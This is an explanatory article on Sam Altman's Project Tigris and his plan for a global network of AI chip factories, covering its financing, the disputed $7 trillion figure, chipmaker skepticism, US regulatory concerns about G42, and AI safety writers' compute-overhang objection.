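# Project Tigris and Sam Altman's plan for a global network of AI chip factories

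## From a chip company to a network of factories, October 2023 to January 2024

Project Tigris was the code name of an AI chip company that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tried to start in the autumn of 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could not get as many chips as it wanted. Altman went to investors in the Gulf and Japan. Press accounts describe his initial plan as a start-up that would compete with the chipmaker Nvidia. By January 2024 he was seeking money for a worldwide network of semiconductor factories, and press reports in February put the cost at up to $7 trillion. Almost everything known about the early months comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times. OpenAI declined to comment each time.

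### How an AI chip reaches a data center

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic that AI models need, mostly multiplying very large grids of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the dominant kind. Nvidia designs them and sends the layouts to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The foundry takes months to print each layout onto discs of silicon, layer upon layer, in a factory called a fab. The discs are then cut and tested, and each working chip is packaged with fast memory. Server makers mount the packages in racks, which a cloud company installs in a data center and supplies with cooling and electricity. An AI developer like OpenAI mostly rents this computing power from cloud companies.

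Spending money on one step does not add capacity at the next. A company with an excellent new design still has to wait for fab capacity, and a finished chip needs a data center and power to run. So it matters whether Altman was proposing to design chips or to manufacture them, and the early reports differ on this.

### What OpenAI paid for depending on Nvidia

Nvidia controlled more than 80 percent of the world market for the chips best suited to AI, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT-owner OpenAI is exploring making its own AI chips* (October 2023). Since 2020 OpenAI had developed its models on a Microsoft supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. Altman had publicly complained that GPUs were scarce, and he called the cost of running the hardware "eye-watering". SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that some GPU customers had waited months for their orders. DCD, a data center trade publication,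 wrote in November that the shortage had limited the scale of OpenAI's training runs and made it harder to serve ChatGPT's users.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated that each ChatGPT query cost about 4 cents. If queries grew to a tenth of the volume of Google search, he calculated, OpenAI would need about $48.1 billion worth of GPUs at first and about $16 billion worth of chips a year after that. At that hypothetical volume, an accelerator that did the same work for 10 percent less would have saved about $4.8 billion at the outset and $1.6 billion a year. Industry veterans told Reuters that a custom chip, one that an AI or cloud company designs for its own use, might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to develop. A buyer on the scale Rasgon described would recover that cost quickly, but a small buyer never would.

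Since at least 2022, OpenAI had been discussing whether to build its own chip, work more closely with Nvidia and other chipmakers, or spread its orders among more suppliers. It had also considered buying a chip company, which Reuters could not identify, and had gone as far as due diligence. Buying a chip company can save time, as it did for Amazon, which acquired the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015. Even so, Reuters expected the work to take several years, during which OpenAI would depend on Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD. Success was not assured, and Meta had scrapped some of its own chips. As of October 2023, OpenAI had not decided whether to go ahead.

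### The Tigris pitch

Altman, meanwhile, was raising money for his own chip company. Bloomberg broke the news the weekend after OpenAI's board dismissed him, in a story Fortune also ran as *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East*. People familiar with the matter said he had traveled to the Middle East in the preceding weeks to find backers for a project code-named Tigris. He pitched a start-up that would build Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's name for the accelerators it designs for itself, which are less flexible than GPUs but do AI work more cheaply. The start-up would compete with Nvidia at lower cost and reduce what OpenAI spent on running ChatGPT and its image generator, Dall-E. The company did not exist yet, and the talks were at an early stage.

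DCD noted that nobody knew whether the chips were for training (building a model), inference (running it to answer users), or both. The aim of cutting ChatGPT's running costs suggests inference, at least in part. Bloomberg did not mention factories in November. A company that designs a chip like a TPU would ordinarily have a foundry make it, as Google does.

Altman had spoken to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Mubadala, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi government, and others. The reports differ on what the money was for. According to Fortune's text, he wanted "tens of billions of dollars" for two ventures together, the chip company and a consumer device he was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Another Bloomberg story from the same weekend, carried by The Japan Times (2023), said the tens of billions were for the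 chip start-up alone and described the device as a separate, multibillion-dollar request to SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son. The combined figure is safer to use because it comes from the fuller account, but how much of it was for chips remains unknown.

OpenAI itself was part of the appeal to investors. The company was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, in an offer led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. SoftBank and others had hoped to take part but ended up on a waitlist for a later sale. Two people told Bloomberg that in the meantime Altman urged investors to consider his new ventures. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, was also interested in backing the chip company, although it had announced its own accelerator, Maia, only days earlier.

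Foreign money on this scale could have prompted a review by US regulators. Philip Ludvigson, a former Treasury official, said in South China Morning Post's *Before OpenAI ousting, CEO Altman tried to raise billions* that passive stakes below 10 percent, without board seats, are less likely to attract scrutiny. Tigris would have had trouble staying within that limit, because three or four state funds cannot supply most of a company's capital and each stay under 10 percent unless they accept unusually poor terms.

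DCD described Tigris as "at least somewhat separate" from OpenAI and could not establish how far OpenAI would be involved. DCD also reported that in the same month OpenAI hired the former head of Google's TPU program to lead its hardware work, so OpenAI was building its own chip expertise well before it had produced a chip.

### The dismissal of 17 November 2023

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, while these talks were under way. In a statement that TelecomTV published as *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, the board said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It did not mention Tigris or any other venture.

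The link to the chip project comes from Bloomberg's sources. In the Fortune version, Altman's side ventures "added complexity" to already strained relations. In The Japan Times version, his ambitions "may have also played a role", after disputes, particularly with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, over AI safety, the pace of development and commercialization. One person told Bloomberg that Sutskever and his allies on the board disliked Altman using OpenAI's name to raise money and worried that the new companies might not share OpenAI's governance model. That is plausible given what Altman was telling investors on the waitlist, but it is one anonymous person's account of other people's motives.

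OpenAI's official explanations give other reasons for Altman's dismissal but do not quite rule out his chip venture. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or anything to do with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar view in March 2024 after reviewing the episode. According to the findings quoted by 9to5Mac (2024), the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. In its own announcement, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a "loss of trust" between the old board and Altman. A chip company outside OpenAI is not clearly among the causes ruled out, and a dispute over one could well have damaged trust.

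Later accounts describe other grievances the directors had. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. It also reports that the directors were surprised to learn he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment vehicle. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, told a jury in May 2026 of a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). The Startup Fund is the closest parallel to Tigris, because in both cases Altman's own position was hard to separate from the company's name. The chip talks probably made a bad relationship worse, but the evidence that they caused the dismissal is weak.

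### From chips to fabs

OpenAI rehired Altman within a week, and he took up the chip project again. On 23 December, Tan, Ludlow and Ghaffary (2023) reported in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI to be second-most valuable U.S. startup* that one set of talks involved $8 billion to $10 billion from G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had become a partner of OpenAI in October. G42 was chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Only one of their sources gave the sum. By January, Bloomberg attributed it to "people" and added that the status of the talks was unclear.

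In December the three reporters still described the goal as making chips that could compete with Nvidia's. They reported that OpenAI itself, not just Altman, was talking to G42. They could not tell whether the chip venture was connected to a funding round that OpenAI was discussing at a valuation of $100 billion or more. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company mentioned in some later coverage, had no part in these talks. It did not launch until 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s new AI investment firm MGX in talks with Altman*.

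The larger plan became public on 20 January 2024, when *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024) reported, citing several people, that Altman intended to use the money to set up a global network of fabs. He would work with established manufacturers, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung were potential partners. He had spoken to SoftBank, again, and to G42, whose Chinese connections were by then causing concern in Congress. The Financial Times published a matching account the same day, which The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI’s Sam Altman in talks with Middle East backers over chip venture* (2024). Altman was discussing both the chips and the plants to make them with Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati investors, and was talking to TSMC about a manufacturing partnership. Two people said that OpenAI would be the new company's main customer, but whether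 OpenAI would also own it had not been settled.

It is hard to say when the plan grew. Ludlow and colleagues wrote that the focus on manufacturing "wasn't previously known", so it may have been part of the plan all along. The New York Times' *Behind OpenAI's Audacious Plan to Make A.I. Flow Like Electricity*, from September 2024, suggests an early date. It cites nine people in reporting that Altman was pitching a multitrillion-dollar program of chip factories and data centers from late 2023. Either he expanded the plan within weeks of his return, or the people who spoke to Bloomberg in November knew only part of it.

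It is also unclear whether the name "Tigris" applied to the factory network. Bloomberg used it in November and December for a company that would make chips to rival Nvidia's. Neither Bloomberg nor the Financial Times used it for the network of fabs in January, but outlets that summarized their reporting did. Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Seeks Billions For AI Chip Manufacturing Venture* credited the name to "earlier reports", and DCD relied on the November story to make the connection. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions* simply called the factory venture Tigris. These outlets may be right, since Ludlow and colleagues treat the work before and after Altman's dismissal as one continuous project, but the direct evidence links the name only to the chip company.

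### Why own a factory?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft had responded to their own dependence on Nvidia by designing custom chips and paying a foundry to make them, which is cheaper than building factories. If a design fails, the company loses what it spent on engineers and trial runs, as Meta did, and goes back to buying GPUs. The foundry pays for the factory and can fill it with other customers' orders.

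A fab owner has no such protection. A custom chip might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but a single state-of-the-art fab can cost tens of billions, and Ludlow and colleagues expected a network of them to take years. The owner has to commit the money long before knowing how much demand there will be when the plant opens, and the chip industry is prone to gluts. Skilled people are also scarce, and an observer quoted by GZERO Media doubted that enough people in the world knew how to run advanced fabs on the scale Altman had in mind. The $8 billion to $10 billion under discussion with G42 would have covered much of the spending of a company that only designed chips, but it would not have paid for one leading-edge plant.

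Altman accepted the extra cost because he expected the spread of AI to cause an industry-wide chip shortage. He thought the industry had to act at once to secure enough supply for near the end of the decade. Some forecasts of AI chip production did fall below projected demand. If he was right, a custom chip would not have been enough. It could lower OpenAI's bills, but it would compete with Nvidia's GPUs for space in the same few fabs and would not increase the total supply of chips. Only new manufacturing capacity would do that, and because fabs take years to build, work on them would have to start before the shortage arrived.

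## What the seven trillion dollars was for, February 2024

A price for the factory network became public on 8 February 2024, in the Wall Street Journal story "Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips and AI". The story said Altman was in talks with investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project that would cost several trillion dollars. Only one person, who was unnamed, gave a range, saying the project could require raising $5 trillion to $7 trillion.

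News coverage soon dropped those qualifications. *OpenAI chief in talks to raise trillions for chips* (2024), a news agency report in Daily Sabah, attributed the $7 trillion to "people familiar with the matter". Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, wrote that Altman "wants to raise up to $7 trillion". The Decoder's *The trillion-dollar question* pointed out that the range came without a time horizon. Seven trillion dollars is $1.4 trillion a year over five years, but about $233 billion a year over thirty.

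### Who would pay, build and buy

Altman wanted Middle Eastern investors to fund dozens of fabs within a few years, and the project would then pay TSMC to build and operate them, according to Daily Sabah. Other companies would run the power plants. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* that OpenAI would commit to being a significant customer, but that the fabs would also sell to others. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure* said Altman preferred sites in the United States, although Tom's Hardware still described the location as an open question.

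The money would go to new factories or existing chip manufacturers, not to OpenAI, and much of it could be debt raised over several years, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman seeking $7 trillion to solve the global chip shortage*. Lenders want some assurance that an unbuilt factory will have customers, so OpenAI's promise to buy chips would have been an important part of the financing.

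OpenAI would have offered weak security for a loan of this size. Its revenue had only just passed $2 billion a year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Mollman's (2024) *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are ‘playing a game of one-upmanship’*. If the project had borrowed $5 trillion at 5 percent, the interest alone would have been $250 billion a year, nearly half of what the world spent on chips in 2023. Lenders would have needed purchase commitments from much larger companies, or guarantees from governments.

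The investors Altman was courting were also small next to the plan. Fortune reported that his talks with G42 involved up to $10 billion, about 0.14 percent of $7 trillion. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that later discussed the infrastructure plan with OpenAI, hoped to reach $100 billion in assets within a few years, according to The Circuit's *Talking Chips* (2024). All of that money would have covered 1.4 percent of the plan.

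### A plan that would have helped Nvidia

The fullest account of the plan came seven months later in *Behind OpenAI’s Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity*, a New York Times article by Metz and Mickle based on accounts from nine people close to OpenAI's discussions. According to the article, which the Oman Observer also ran, the original plan was for the UAE to pay for several chip plants, at up to $43 billion each. That would lower manufacturing costs for companies like TSMC. Nvidia could then get more chips from TSMC, and OpenAI and other companies would put them into new data centers. Altman and his colleagues discussed building the data centers in the UAE, which had electricity to spare, while a lack of power was already making new ones hard to build in the United States.

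The saving for TSMC presumably came from the investors' capital. If Emirati investors bought the building and the machines, they would take on much of the risk that a foundry normally bears, and TSMC could charge less per chip. The investors would still want a return, so chips would be cheaper only if the investors accepted a lower return than TSMC's shareholders would, or waited longer for it.

According to Fortune, Altman had pitched a rival to Nvidia in 2023. If successful, the rival would have taken sales from Nvidia, whereas the plan that Metz and Mickle described would have removed the main limit on Nvidia's sales. OpenAI would have gained from a larger supply of chips whoever designed them. The two ideas are compatible, since the same foundry can make chips for both OpenAI and Nvidia, but a chip of OpenAI's own was no longer essential. Tom's Hardware concluded in February that Altman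 was apparently not going to found a company to develop processors.

In September 2024, Metz and Mickle described a "loose federation" of data center builders, investors and chipmakers, and found it still unclear who would pay, who would receive the money and what they would build.

### Thirty-six factories

Altman gave his most specific version of the plan in Taiwan, at TSMC's headquarters, shortly after he began raising money. He put the cost of 36 chip plants, along with more data centers, at $7 trillion, and told the company's executives that the work would take many years. Metz and Mickle got this account from two people "briefed on" the conversation, who may not have been in the room, but it matches the $7 trillion and "dozens" of plants in the Journal's story. TSMC's executives did not take the proposal seriously.

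The cost of a plant helps show how much of the $7 trillion the 36 plants would have used. Tom's Hardware put the cost of a leading-edge fab in early 2024 at $20 billion to $30 billion and expected it to rise considerably. The Times gave a price of $43 billion, the highest in any of these accounts.

| Price per fab | Cost of 36 fabs | Share of $5 trillion | Share of $7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
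| $20 billion | $0.72 trillion | 14% | 10% |
| $30 billion | $1.08 trillion | 22% | 15% |
| $43 billion | $1.55 trillion | 31% | 22% |

At the highest price, the fabs account for 22 percent of $7 trillion. The other $5.45 trillion must have been mainly for data centers, the chips and servers inside them, and the power plants to run them. In September 2024 Altman showed White House officials a study that priced one data center of the kind OpenAI wanted, with 2 million AI chips and 5 gigawatts of power, at $100 billion. At that price, $5.45 trillion would pay for about 54 of them.

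Analysts who assumed the whole sum was for factories reached very different results. Nover reports in *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star* that Alexis Serfaty of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group thought $7 trillion would buy 300 fabs. That is about $23 billion each, a fair price for early 2024, but Altman had asked TSMC for only about an eighth as many fabs.

Comparisons with the chip industry have a similar problem, because they set many years of spending, most of it outside the industry, against one year inside it. Seven trillion dollars was about 13 times the chip industry's 2023 sales of $527 billion, and about 70 times the roughly $100 billion a year that chipmakers were spending on manufacturing equipment. Hutcheson, in *Sam Altman’s $7T play to save the semiconductor industry*, gave lower multiples of around 10 and 50, which fit the $5 trillion end of the range.

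Comparing the fabs alone is fairer. Thirty-six fabs would cost $1.55 trillion, about three years of world chip sales. If two-thirds of that went on equipment, it would equal about ten years of the entire industry's equipment purchases, on top of what TSMC, Samsung and Intel were already buying. Equipment makers could not have supplied that much "in the next few years", the Journal's timing, so the "many years" Altman reportedly mentioned to TSMC is more believable.

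### What kind of number it was

A week after the Journal's story, The Information published a rebuttal under the headline "No, Sam Altman Isn’t Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips". Altman had privately told people that the $7 trillion figure was the total that all participants in such a venture would need to invest over a period of years. It covered everything from land and power for data centers to making the chips.

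A company that raises $7 trillion has to persuade investors to provide it, whereas a total of what everybody would invest includes money that Altman would not have to raise, such as a utility's spending on its own power plant or a cloud company's spending on its own servers. Such a total can also count some dollars twice. When a data center owner buys accelerators, part of the price repays the investors who built the fab, so counting both the fab and the accelerators overstates how much new money the venture needs. Revenue from the first plants could also help pay for later ones.

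The calculation for the 36 plants supports The Information's account. If most of the money was for things other than fabs, $7 trillion looks more like a total for the whole supply chain than a budget for a chip company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that same week that he expected the world to need $1 trillion worth of new data centers in the next four to five years. At that pace, investing $7 trillion would take about 30 years.

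Altman's public statements were less clear. The day before the Journal's story appeared, he wrote on X that the world needed more fabs, energy and data centers than people were planning to build, and that "openai will try to help!" The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet* reproduces the post. OpenAI told the Journal that it had held "productive discussions" about the supply of chips, energy and data centers and would keep the US government informed. In the remarks Daily Sabah relayed, the company neither confirmed nor disputed the sum. Altman did not correct the figure in his next two posts on the subject. In the first, he joked, after an expletive, "why not 8". In the second, he replied to critics of the plan that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about why it would fail, as Daniel reported.

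Altman came closer to a denial on 21 February, on stage with Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, but reports of the exchange differed. Fierce Electronics wrote that Altman denied having said it would take $7 trillion, and quoted him as saying, "You can always find some anonymous source to say something, I guess". The Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2024), wrote that he "dodged" the question. He acknowledged a "kernel of truth", that the world would need far more computing power and a global investment to provide it, and added, "We are not in a place where we have numbers yet."

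Altman went further in March, when the podcast host Lex Fridman mistakenly suggested that he had tweeted about needing $7 trillion. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman answered that he had not, and that he had never said "We're raising $7 trillion". He said his joke about eight trillion was something he did "once there's misinformation out in the world".

But he also defended the scale of the idea. He told Fridman that the market for phone chips is limited because most people own one phone and replace it every couple of years. By his rough count, that comes to 3 billion chips a year, and a manufacturer that made ten times as many could not sell them all. He thought demand for computing power would depend on the price, as demand for energy does. People might use AI only for something like curing cancer if computing were expensive, but if it were cheap, he would also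 have AI read his email all day. On this view, the number of fabs the world needs is not fixed, and any estimate of the total cost depends heavily on the assumed price of computing. Altman also called energy the hardest part of the problem and mentioned chip fabrication last, which fits a plan to spend most of the money outside the fabs.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois gave the company's firmest denial to Metz and Mickle in September 2024: "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects." She acknowledged that AI infrastructure worldwide could cost trillions over several decades, but said OpenAI was exploring something on the scale of hundreds of billions.

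Most of these accounts are consistent if $7 trillion was Altman's estimate of a total cost, shared among many companies over a long time. He could then have given TSMC the figure and still have told Fridman truthfully that he never said he was raising it. The Journal's source, who said the project "could require" raising that much, may have heard the same estimate and mistaken it for a fundraising target. Bourgeois's remark about trillions spent by everyone is close to The Information's account, but she was forecasting what the world would spend, while The Information reported the cost of a venture Altman was proposing.

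Some observers doubted that the number meant much. The Decoder speculated that Altman had deliberately exaggerated it to make a smaller sum easier to raise, and Sam Lessin, an investor and former Facebook executive quoted by Mollman, accused him of picking "the biggest number we can think of". Neither had evidence of Altman's intentions. The figure of 36 plants seems too specific for a pure publicity stunt, although nobody has published a calculation that gets from 36 plants to $7 trillion.

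Two of the denials are harder to accept. Altman said in February that there were no numbers yet. But if the Times's two sources are right, he had given TSMC's executives both a sum and a number of factories, apparently before then, since the visit came "shortly after he started his fundraising effort." At most, he could have meant that nothing was settled. Bourgeois's "nor have we ever" contradicts the nine people who told Metz and Mickle that Altman had pitched a multitrillion-dollar effort and later scaled it down to hundreds of billions. She may have been speaking only of OpenAI's own share of the spending, but the company's plans later exceeded even that limit. By November 2025, its planned spending on computing infrastructure had reached $1.4 trillion, according to Quartz.

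## Objections from chipmakers, Washington and AI safety writers

Altman needed TSMC to build and run his factories, but its executives found the idea absurd. After he presented his plan for 36 plants, they began calling him a "podcasting bro", one person told Metz and Mickle of the New York Times, whose article the Oman Observer republished. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, was more polite in public. A Bloomberg columnist asked him about Altman's plans in June 2024, on the day Wei also became chairman, according to Tom's Hardware's *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* (2024). "He is very aggressive, too aggressive for me to believe," Wei said, according to Reuters, which Business Insider's *Sam Altman's $7 trillion chip ambitions are 'too aggressive,' TSMC chief says* (2024) quotes.

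### The cost of an idle factory

A fab costs its owner almost as much when it is idle as when it is busy. If a plant costs $30 billion and the owner spreads that over ten years, it costs $3 billion a year before anyone buys silicon or electricity. At 80 percent of capacity, the fixed cost per chip is a quarter higher than at full capacity, and at 60 percent it is two-thirds higher. Thirty-six such plants would cost $108 billion a year, and running them all at 60 percent would waste about $43 billion of that.

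TSMC worried that it could not fill more than 30 new fabs. It needed to keep its plants at least 80 percent busy, and its projections did not show enough demand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC*. Orders can also fall quickly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that use of TSMC's 7-nanometer production lines fell from about 83 percent to below 60 percent within two quarters during an earlier slump in phone and PC sales. Use of even its best lines at the time dropped to about 88 percent.

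Under Altman's plan, outside investors would have paid for the plants, which should have eased TSMC's fears. But TSMC would still have been running factories that competed with its own, and in a glut they would have lowered the prices it could charge everywhere.

Customers also have reason to exaggerate their needs, because they do not pay for the factory if they are wrong. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, described AI customers who asked for three, five or ten fabs. "I can hardly believe that one," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC founder says unnamed customers want 10 new fabs*. He expected real demand to fall between tens of thousands of wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) and tens of fabs. Altman's promise that OpenAI would be a major customer did not prove the demand was real, since OpenAI was losing money.

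TSMC's expansion was much smaller than the one Altman proposed, but it still faced obstacles that had little to do with money. In June 2025 Wei said he had told President Trump that TSMC would find it "very, very difficult" to finish its American expansion in five years, because there were too few skilled workers. Fortune (2025) also reported that TSMC was delaying work in Japan because of local traffic, which had turned a drive of 10 to 15 minutes into one of almost an hour.

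### Jensen Huang's faster chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objected to the size of the sum. Four days after the Wall Street Journal's story, he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that people should not assume they would simply buy more computers. Computers would also get faster, "and therefore the total amount that you need is not as much", as Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Tech Advances Will Keep AI Cost in Check* (2024) quoted him. He forecast $1 trillion worth of new data centers within four or five years, doubling what the world already had. Without faster computers, he joked, the industry would need 14 planets, three galaxies and four more suns. Sasha Luccioni, the climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, called the natural resources the plan would require "mind-boggling", according to Fortune (2024).

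Huang said Nvidia had improved AI performance a million times over in ten years, Tom's Hardware reported. That means performance quadrupled every year. If the price of computing fell at the same rate, the computing that cost $7 trillion in 2024 would cost about $7 billion five years later.

Huang's argument for better chips over more factories holds only if people want a fixed amount of computing, and AI developers had not behaved that way. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave rough training costs of $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4. Although chips improved throughout that period, OpenAI spent about 2,500 times as much on GPT-4 as on GPT-2, and used the better chips to build bigger models. Altman expected demand to behave this way. Huang also had a commercial reason to prefer better chips to more factories,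 since Nvidia sells the better chips.

### Did demand outrun the forecasts?

Altman's best answer to the chipmakers was that they were forecasting AI demand from the history of phones and PCs. Some evidence supported him. In May 2024 a TSMC factory director said the company had more than tripled its 3-nanometer chip capacity in a year and still could not meet demand, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Says Tripling 3nm Capacity This Year Still Not Enough* (2024). A year later Wei himself said that "AI demand far exceeds supply", as TechSoda's *TSMC Chairman Gives Optimistic Outlook Amid Global Uncertainty* reported.

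By 2026 Huang's Dubai forecast looked far too low. The chip analyst Dylan Patel put the industry's capital spending that year at a little over $1 trillion, about what Huang had expected it to add in four or five years. At that rate, spending $7 trillion would take about seven years, not the thirty that Huang's forecast implied. Huang had also changed his tone, describing in Davos how companies and governments were spending trillions on the "largest infrastructure buildout in human history", including chip factories, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO says AI boom is fueling the 'largest' infrastructure buildout*.

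Altman was right that demand would rise, and TSMC and Nvidia were too cautious, but this does not show that 36 new fabs would have been full. Customers queue whether a foundry is short of capacity by a tenth or by half, so a queue does not show how many more fabs are needed. Most fabs started in 2024 would also have produced little by 2026. They would have needed customers at the end of the decade and for years afterwards, and nobody knows what demand will be then.

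TSMC can also tolerate a shortage more easily than its AI customers, who have to wait and pay more for chips. If it builds too much, TSMC and its investors are left with idle plants. Wei remained skeptical of newcomers during the boom. In June 2026 a shareholder asked him about Elon Musk's "terafab", a planned plant that would process a million wafers a month, about ten times as many as one of TSMC's largest. Wei wished Musk "good luck" and said it would take a long time, KrASIA reported.

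### What Washington could block

The US government had several ways to stop the plan. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nover that companies needed licenses to export certain chips to the UAE. A data center there would therefore have needed US approval for Nvidia's best accelerators, and a fab would probably have needed it for American machinery. Building in the United States would have avoided the export problem, but Emirati investment in an American chip company could still have prompted a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for national security risks. Dohmen thought Washington wanted more chip factories at home but would be reluctant to accept them with the UAE government involved.

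The first Trump administration had set precedents by blocking Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the chip designer Qualcomm, and by stopping a private equity firm with Chinese funding from buying Lattice Semiconductor. Nover added that regulators might object on antitrust grounds if Altman controlled both a leading AI company and its chip supply.

One case involved Rain AI, which was designing chips that save power by processing data close to where they store it. Altman invested in 2018, and a year later OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent to buy $51 million worth of Rain's chips, according to The Information. In 2022 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round. CFIUS later told Prosperity7 to give up its stake, and the fund sold its shares to a Silicon Valley firm, according to people familiar with the matter cited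 in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). CFIUS would not discuss the case.

Bloomberg could not establish whether Rain had anything to do with Tigris, but the difference in size between the two deals matters more. US officials had undone a Saudi investment in Rain's $25 million round, when its technology was still at an early stage. Altman was discussing $8 billion to $10 billion with G42, more than 300 times that entire round. OpenAI never bought Rain's chips, because the purchase depended on a successful trial. Rain later looked for a buyer, failed to find one and all but closed, and OpenAI bought some of its patents.

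### G42 and China

Critics feared that American technology would pass through the UAE to China. Some White House officials and congressional leaders thought Altman's infrastructure could give China a back door, according to the Oman Observer. Sihao Huang, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, said there was evidence that some Emirati universities had worked with Chinese universities tied to Beijing's military.

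G42 was a particular worry. On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to investigate the company and to consider putting it and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). American firms generally need a license to supply controlled technology to the foreign organizations on that list. Gallagher wrote that G42 had active relationships with the sanctioned Chinese companies Huawei and BGI, and that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had ties to a network of companies supporting China's military. He also wrote that hardware bought from American suppliers could end up with G42's Chinese affiliates. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), named OpenAI among G42's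 American partners.

Gallagher's letter described a risk of diversion but did not document a case in which G42 had passed restricted chips to China. G42 denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and military and called a worldwide network of partners "standard practice among global technology companies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). Even so, an Entity List designation would have seriously harmed Altman's plan, because one of its likely investors would have had trouble buying the chips the plan was meant to produce.

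G42 sided with the United States. Xiao had already said it would drop its Chinese suppliers, explaining, "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2024). In February 2024 he said that G42 had divested all its Chinese investments (Bloomberg, *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, 2024). Gallagher welcomed the news. Two months later Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42.

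Some of the Chinese holdings stayed in Abu Dhabi, however. According to EnterpriseAM, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over management of G42's $10 billion China-focused technology fund, which reportedly still held stakes in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the online retailer JD.com. This reduced G42's own exposure but would have been less reassuring to officials worried about the UAE as a whole.

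Altman told US officials that if the United States did not work with the UAE, China would. That argument is reasonable for diplomacy and investment, since the UAE had money to spend and had dealt with China before, but it is weaker for AI chips. As a later ChinaTalk article pointed out, China was short of chips and could not make more, so every accelerator it sent to the Gulf would be one fewer at home. China also could not offer the UAE a leading-edge fab network. Washington later approved AI projects in the UAE, so it objected more to the terms of Emirati involvement than to the involvement itself.

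### The compute overhang

AI safety writers objected that the plan contradicted the account of safe AI development Altman had given a year earlier, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He used "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans. "Takeoff" is the passage from the first such system to much more powerful ones. Altman thought a slow takeoff was easier to make safe, because people would have time to study each system and adapt before the next arrived. He also thought that building AGI sooner would make a slow takeoff more likely, "due to less of a compute overhang".

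An overhang builds up when computing power grows faster than developers' ability to use it. If developers stopped advancing AI for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful, someone who then found a better method could apply it to all the accumulated hardware, and AI abilities might leap within months. If developers instead make full use of existing chips all along, a better method has less spare hardware to exploit, and progress depends on the supply of new chips, which normally grows slowly.

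Altman now wanted the supply of chips to grow fast. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the overhang argument were "feeling betrayed". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the chip plan invalidated the whole justification for OpenAI's strategy. He argued that nobody could credibly multiply investment in hardware and also claim to be hurrying to prevent an overhang. He also thought the United States would be "utterly insane" to let the factories go to the UAE, although their location was never settled.

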